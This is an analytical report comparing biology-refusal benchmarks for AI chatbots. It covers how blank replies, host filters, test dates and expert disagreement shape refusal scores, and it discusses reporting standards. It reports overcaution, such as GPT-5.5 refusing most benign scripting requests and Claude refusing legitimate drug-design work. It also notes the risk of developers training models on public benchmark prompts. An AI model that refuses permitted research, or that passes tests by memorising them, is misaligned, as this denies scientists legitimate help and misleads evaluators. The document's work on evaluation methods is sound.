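Reasoning models sometimes return no answer. They write out their reasoning first, and if that uses up their output allowance, the user receives a blank response. At least one user has reported that Kimi K2.6 often finished its reasoning and then gave no answer, even to harmless questions about Japanese culture.

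The three teams score blank replies differently. RefusalBench counts a blank as a refusal on its 15 openly harmful prompts. In its main test, it groups blanks that did not come from a safety filter with off-topic and unfinished replies, which the paper counts as refusals in some places but not in others. BioTIER can count a blank as an answer because of what the model's reasoning contains, and BioSecBench-Refusal counts it as not blocked. If BioSecBench-Refusal had counted blank runs as refusals, its average refusal rate would have been about 10 percentage points higher.

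Suppose a model refuses 10 prompts out of 100, answers 70, and returns blank responses to the other 20 after working out an answer in its reasoning. Its refusal rate would be 10% under BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal, but 30% under RefusalBench's rule for openly harmful prompts, which counts the blanks as refusals.

Blank replies could therefore explain Kimi's results, but the evidence is mixed. Kimi's refusal rate was between 91% and 97% in every risk tier, which fits a cause unrelated to risk. However, RefusalBench's judges put only 0.9% of Kimi's dual-use replies in the off-topic or unfinished class, where blanks should have gone. The hypothesis works only if the team's software recorded blanks as filter blocks, and the paper does not report that it did.

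In RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues included scripting requests, which ask for analysis code, as a control because a well-calibrated model should almost never refuse them. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of them, but only 57% of requests to predict a protein's structure. DeepSeek R1 also had trouble with scripting. The paper's widest definition of refusal includes replies that were off-topic, blank or cut short, and nearly all of DeepSeek R1's replies of this kind to benign requests came from scripting requests. A low output limit would cause this pattern because code takes many words, but the paper does not give the limit.

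For GPT-5.5, a filter is the better explanation, because OpenAI's filter also blocked 40% of BioSecBench-Refusal's routine tasks, many of which involve computation. For Kimi, the published data do not show which explanation is better.

### Test dates

Test dates explain little of the difference between the first runs. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 11 May and Grok 4.20 on 12 May, at most a few weeks apart from Weidener and colleagues' tests. It tested Kimi K2.6 on 8 June. Kimi's weights could not have changed between the two groups' tests, but its host's filters could have.

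Dates matter much more when comparing RefusalBench's results with a later BioTIER run. By 2 July, after the safeguard drift that SecureBio recorded, Grok's two scores, which had nearly matched at 81.7% and 80.2%, were 14 points apart, and Gemini's gap had doubled from 28 points to 56. A reader who did not know the dates might blame the judges or the prompts for a change that the developers had made.

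### An experiment that could separate the causes

RefusalBench's main prompts are public, so anyone could test the competing explanations for Kimi's results. A tester could send the 47 benign prompts to Kimi K2.6 five times each under the original conditions (235 requests), then repeat the test four times, changing only the host, the system prompt, the reasoning level or the output limit each time. The five conditions would take 1,175 requests in total.

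If refusals fell from about 90% to almost nothing when the output limit rose, blank replies would be the cause. If they fell only on a different host, a filter would be the likely cause. If they stayed near 90% throughout, Kimi itself probably refuses design tasks. Testers should also save the stop code for every reply, since it can show whether a filter blocked the reply or the reply ran out of space.

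### Disagreement about which refusals are correct

Even with identical settings and judges, the benchmarks would still score some replies differently, because their designers disagree about which requests a chatbot should refuse.

The clearest conflict is over toxin binders. One of RefusalBench's published dual-use prompts asks for a protein that binds a toxin from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, and a model gains credit for refusing it under the paper's main version of Youden's J. BioSecBench-Refusal classes its cobra-toxin binder task as routine, so a refusal there counts as strictness towards legitimate research. A chatbot that consistently refuses or consistently answers such requests will therefore look good on one benchmark and bad on the other.

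The effect on a score can be large. Nine of RefusalBench's 47 dual-use prompts ask for binders to proteins from dangerous organisms or to toxins. A model that answered all nine, refused the other 38 and never refused a benign request would score 38 ÷ 47 = 0.81. If the benchmark counted those nine as requests a model should answer, the same model would get a perfect score.

Weidener and colleagues seem to hold both views. In their discussion, they give designing drugs against disease-causing organisms as an example of work in this tier, and they criticise Claude for refusing it regardless of the research context. The criticism is reasonable, but it undermines the assumption behind their main score.

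BioTIER's experts judged each question by what it asks for, so they could treat a request to neutralise a toxin differently from a request to make one more potent. Their choices are also open to dispute. In one published example, a user whose biosafety committee has flagged a vaccine proposal wants help explaining its benefits. BioTIER's policy is that a public chatbot should refuse and a chatbot for verified researchers should help. Many scientists would consider this request ordinary paperwork, but the experts were presumably concerned that the same help could get a dangerous project past a committee.

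Part of the disagreement is about who is asking. Wintermute and colleagues argue that an open consumer chatbot and a platform for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard, and BioTIER has separate rules for the two. RefusalBench's system prompt describes the model as a research assistant but gives no information about the user. A developer could reasonably refuse the toxin binder request in one product and help with it in another, so whether "the model" should refuse depends on the product.

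When developers disagree with a benchmark about which questions a model should refuse, the result can also look like a safety failure. On one of BioTIER's restricted themes, 36 of the 52 models answered all 12 questions in most runs, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model, answered six. Marshall and colleagues call this a blind spot shared across the industry. They may be right, but the result would be the same if most developers had reviewed these questions and judged them acceptable to answer. The team withholds the theme's name for safety, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

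Because more testing of models won't resolve these disputes, a better step would be to have several independent groups of experts judge the same prompts and publish how often they agree. RefusalBench's 141 public prompts would be a good place to start. Each expert could give two verdicts, one for an anonymous user and one for a verified researcher, to show how much of the disagreement disappears when everyone has the same user in mind.

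### Secrecy and checking

Researchers who publish every prompt let others check their work, but they may also help people who want to misuse a chatbot, and they let developers train models to pass the test. If researchers publish nothing, readers have to trust them. The three benchmarks each publish some of their material, but in different amounts.

Weidener and colleagues fixed their 141 main prompts before testing any model and published all of them, so they could not drop prompts that gave inconvenient results. They withheld the 15 openly harmful prompts but published a hash of each one, a short code calculated from its text that changes completely if a single letter changes. An approved researcher who later receives the prompts can use the hashes to confirm that they are the ones the team registered. The hashes do not show whether a prompt deserved a refusal, so readers must rely on the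 team's written criteria for that, such as the absence of any medical or defensive purpose.

SecureBio publishes nine of BioTIER's 542 questions, three from each set, and a description of every theme. Developers can request the full benchmark to evaluate their models, and organisations with a track record in AI safety research can request the data. This access has already allowed Meta and Reflection AI to publish their own results. But a developer with the questions could train a model on them, so SecureBio has kept back a separate set. A much higher score on the shared questions than on the reserved ones would suggest that the model had been trained on the shared ones.

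Wintermute and colleagues publish only two tasks, one hazardous and one routine. The hazardous tasks depend on concealment, so publishing them would create a risk and spoil the test. But the 61 routine tasks come from published research, so there is less reason to withhold them. Releasing even 20 would let outside biologists judge whether the work is as ordinary as they claim, which matters because the paper's main finding is that agents refuse so much of it.

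RefusalBench's main prompts are public, so any developer can now train a model on them. Future scores may therefore improve without any change in how the model treats similar requests. RefusalBench assigns prompts to tiers by fixed rules and draws its proteins from public databases, so a tester could check for this by writing a new set to the same rules and comparing the results.

For requests that are too dangerous to publish, the best arrangement is probably to have a second institution hold the full set. It could confirm the hashes, review whether each request deserves a refusal, and repeat the test on a sample of models. Readers would then have to trust that institution instead of the team that wrote the benchmark.

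### What a comparison has to report

Each difference between the benchmarks points to a detail that someone would need to repeat the test. The table shows which of these details are included in the benchmarks' papers and in the transcripts that scientists gave The New York Times.

| Needed to repeat the test | Times transcripts | RefusalBench | BioTIER | BioSecBench-Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
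| **Exact model version** | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Access path and host** | No | Services listed, but not matched to every model | Partly | Agent software named |
| **Test date** | Rarely | Month | Day | No |
| **System prompt** | No | Yes, word for word | No | No |
| **Reasoning setting** | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Output limit** | No | No | No | No |
| **Prompts** | Withheld | 141 public, 15 withheld | Nine public, rest on request | Two public, rest restricted |
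| **Attempts per prompt** | No | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| **Rule for blank replies** | Not needed | Inconsistent | Yes | Yes |
| **Judges' agreement with people** | Not needed | Not given | About 96% | Not given |

No source meets every requirement on the list, and different sources miss different ones. RefusalBench is the easiest to rerun because anyone can download its main prompts and the exact system prompt. BioTIER gives the best record of test dates and the models' reasoning effort. None of the three papers gives the output limit, but it is easy to report, as Reflection AI's report does (65,536 tokens, or roughly 50,000 words).

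Marshall and colleagues report that their judges agreed with people about as often as with one another. Weidener and colleagues had an expert review a tenth of the replies on which their three judges disagreed, but do not publish how often the expert sided with the majority. Reviewing only disputed replies would also miss mistakes that all three judges made.

To judge whether one model is better than another, a reader needs more than repeated tests. The reader also needs refusal rates for requests that deserve an answer and for requests that do not, and the rule that separates the two. All three benchmarks provide these rates and the rule, but the Times transcripts do not.

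A newspaper shouldn't have to meet the whole list, because a single transcript supports a smaller claim. The reporter should state the model version, the date, how the scientist accessed the model, any special permissions, and the number of attempts. An independent expert should see the full conversation, as seven did for the Times. An article could include all of this in two sentences without publishing anything dangerous.

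Of the items on the list, the access path matters most for Claude, because filters produce most of its refusals. The host and output limit matter more for an open-weight model such as Kimi. A short report that included this information would be more useful than a long one that described the statistics in detail but left out the settings.

### Work towards a shared standard

Several groups are trying to make biological tests of AI easier to compare, though most of their work is about what models can do rather than what they refuse.

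*STREAM* (2025) is a standard for how developers' model reports describe benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. It does not directly cover uplift trials or red-teaming, which use different methods, but its authors expect many of the same considerations to apply there. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, covers all three kinds of test but is an early proposal.

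The proposal most relevant to the problems in this section is *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. It recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the rate at which their models refuse harmless prompts. It also recommends assessing each major way of offering a model separately, because access tiers and platforms can have different safeguards.

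Following those two recommendations would have prevented some of the confusion described above. A developer would publish separate figures for its app and its developer interface, and would always report a high refusal rate alongside its effect on legitimate users. The report also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine several measures into one rating. Policymakers would find this easier to use, but it could hide the same kind of disagreement that Youden's J does, because someone has to decide how much each measure counts. GovAI says developers can act on its recommendations now, but they remain voluntary.

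SecureBio, an outside tester, helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for such testing, and now follows it. SecureBio tests models in a form as close as possible to what customers will use, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks developers for a version without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure the model's knowledge separately from the information the finished product will provide. That distinction would help explain why the same model gets different results in different tests.

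NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, have also launched an international working group on how to evaluate models' biological ability, with technical input from SecureBio. Its experts come from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group does not address refusals, but including China matters for both kinds of evaluation because Chinese developers make several of the most capable open-weight models, which a standard followed only by Western companies would not cover.

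Governments have moved more slowly on this problem. Marshall and colleagues want regulators to refer to standardised benchmarks. They point out that the European Union's AI Act has placed obligations on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, which pushes companies to make their risk assessments more uniform. The British and American institutes have tested Kimi K3 together, but for hacking. No government institute or official standards body appears to have adopted a common public test of biology refusals.

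Marshall and colleagues want developers to adopt a shared minimum standard, but they acknowledge that if every developer trained its models and filters on the same definition, they could all miss the same hazards. Varied tests and regular revisions would reduce that risk, which is a good reason to keep several benchmarks even if their authors agree on how to report results.

Agreement on how to report tests will probably come sooner than agreement on what chatbots should refuse. Researchers lose little by publishing the system prompt, date and output limit, and those details might be enough to explain Kimi's results. Deciding whether a chatbot should help a stranger design a binder for a toxin requires a judgement about risk that biologists, developers and governments have not yet made together.
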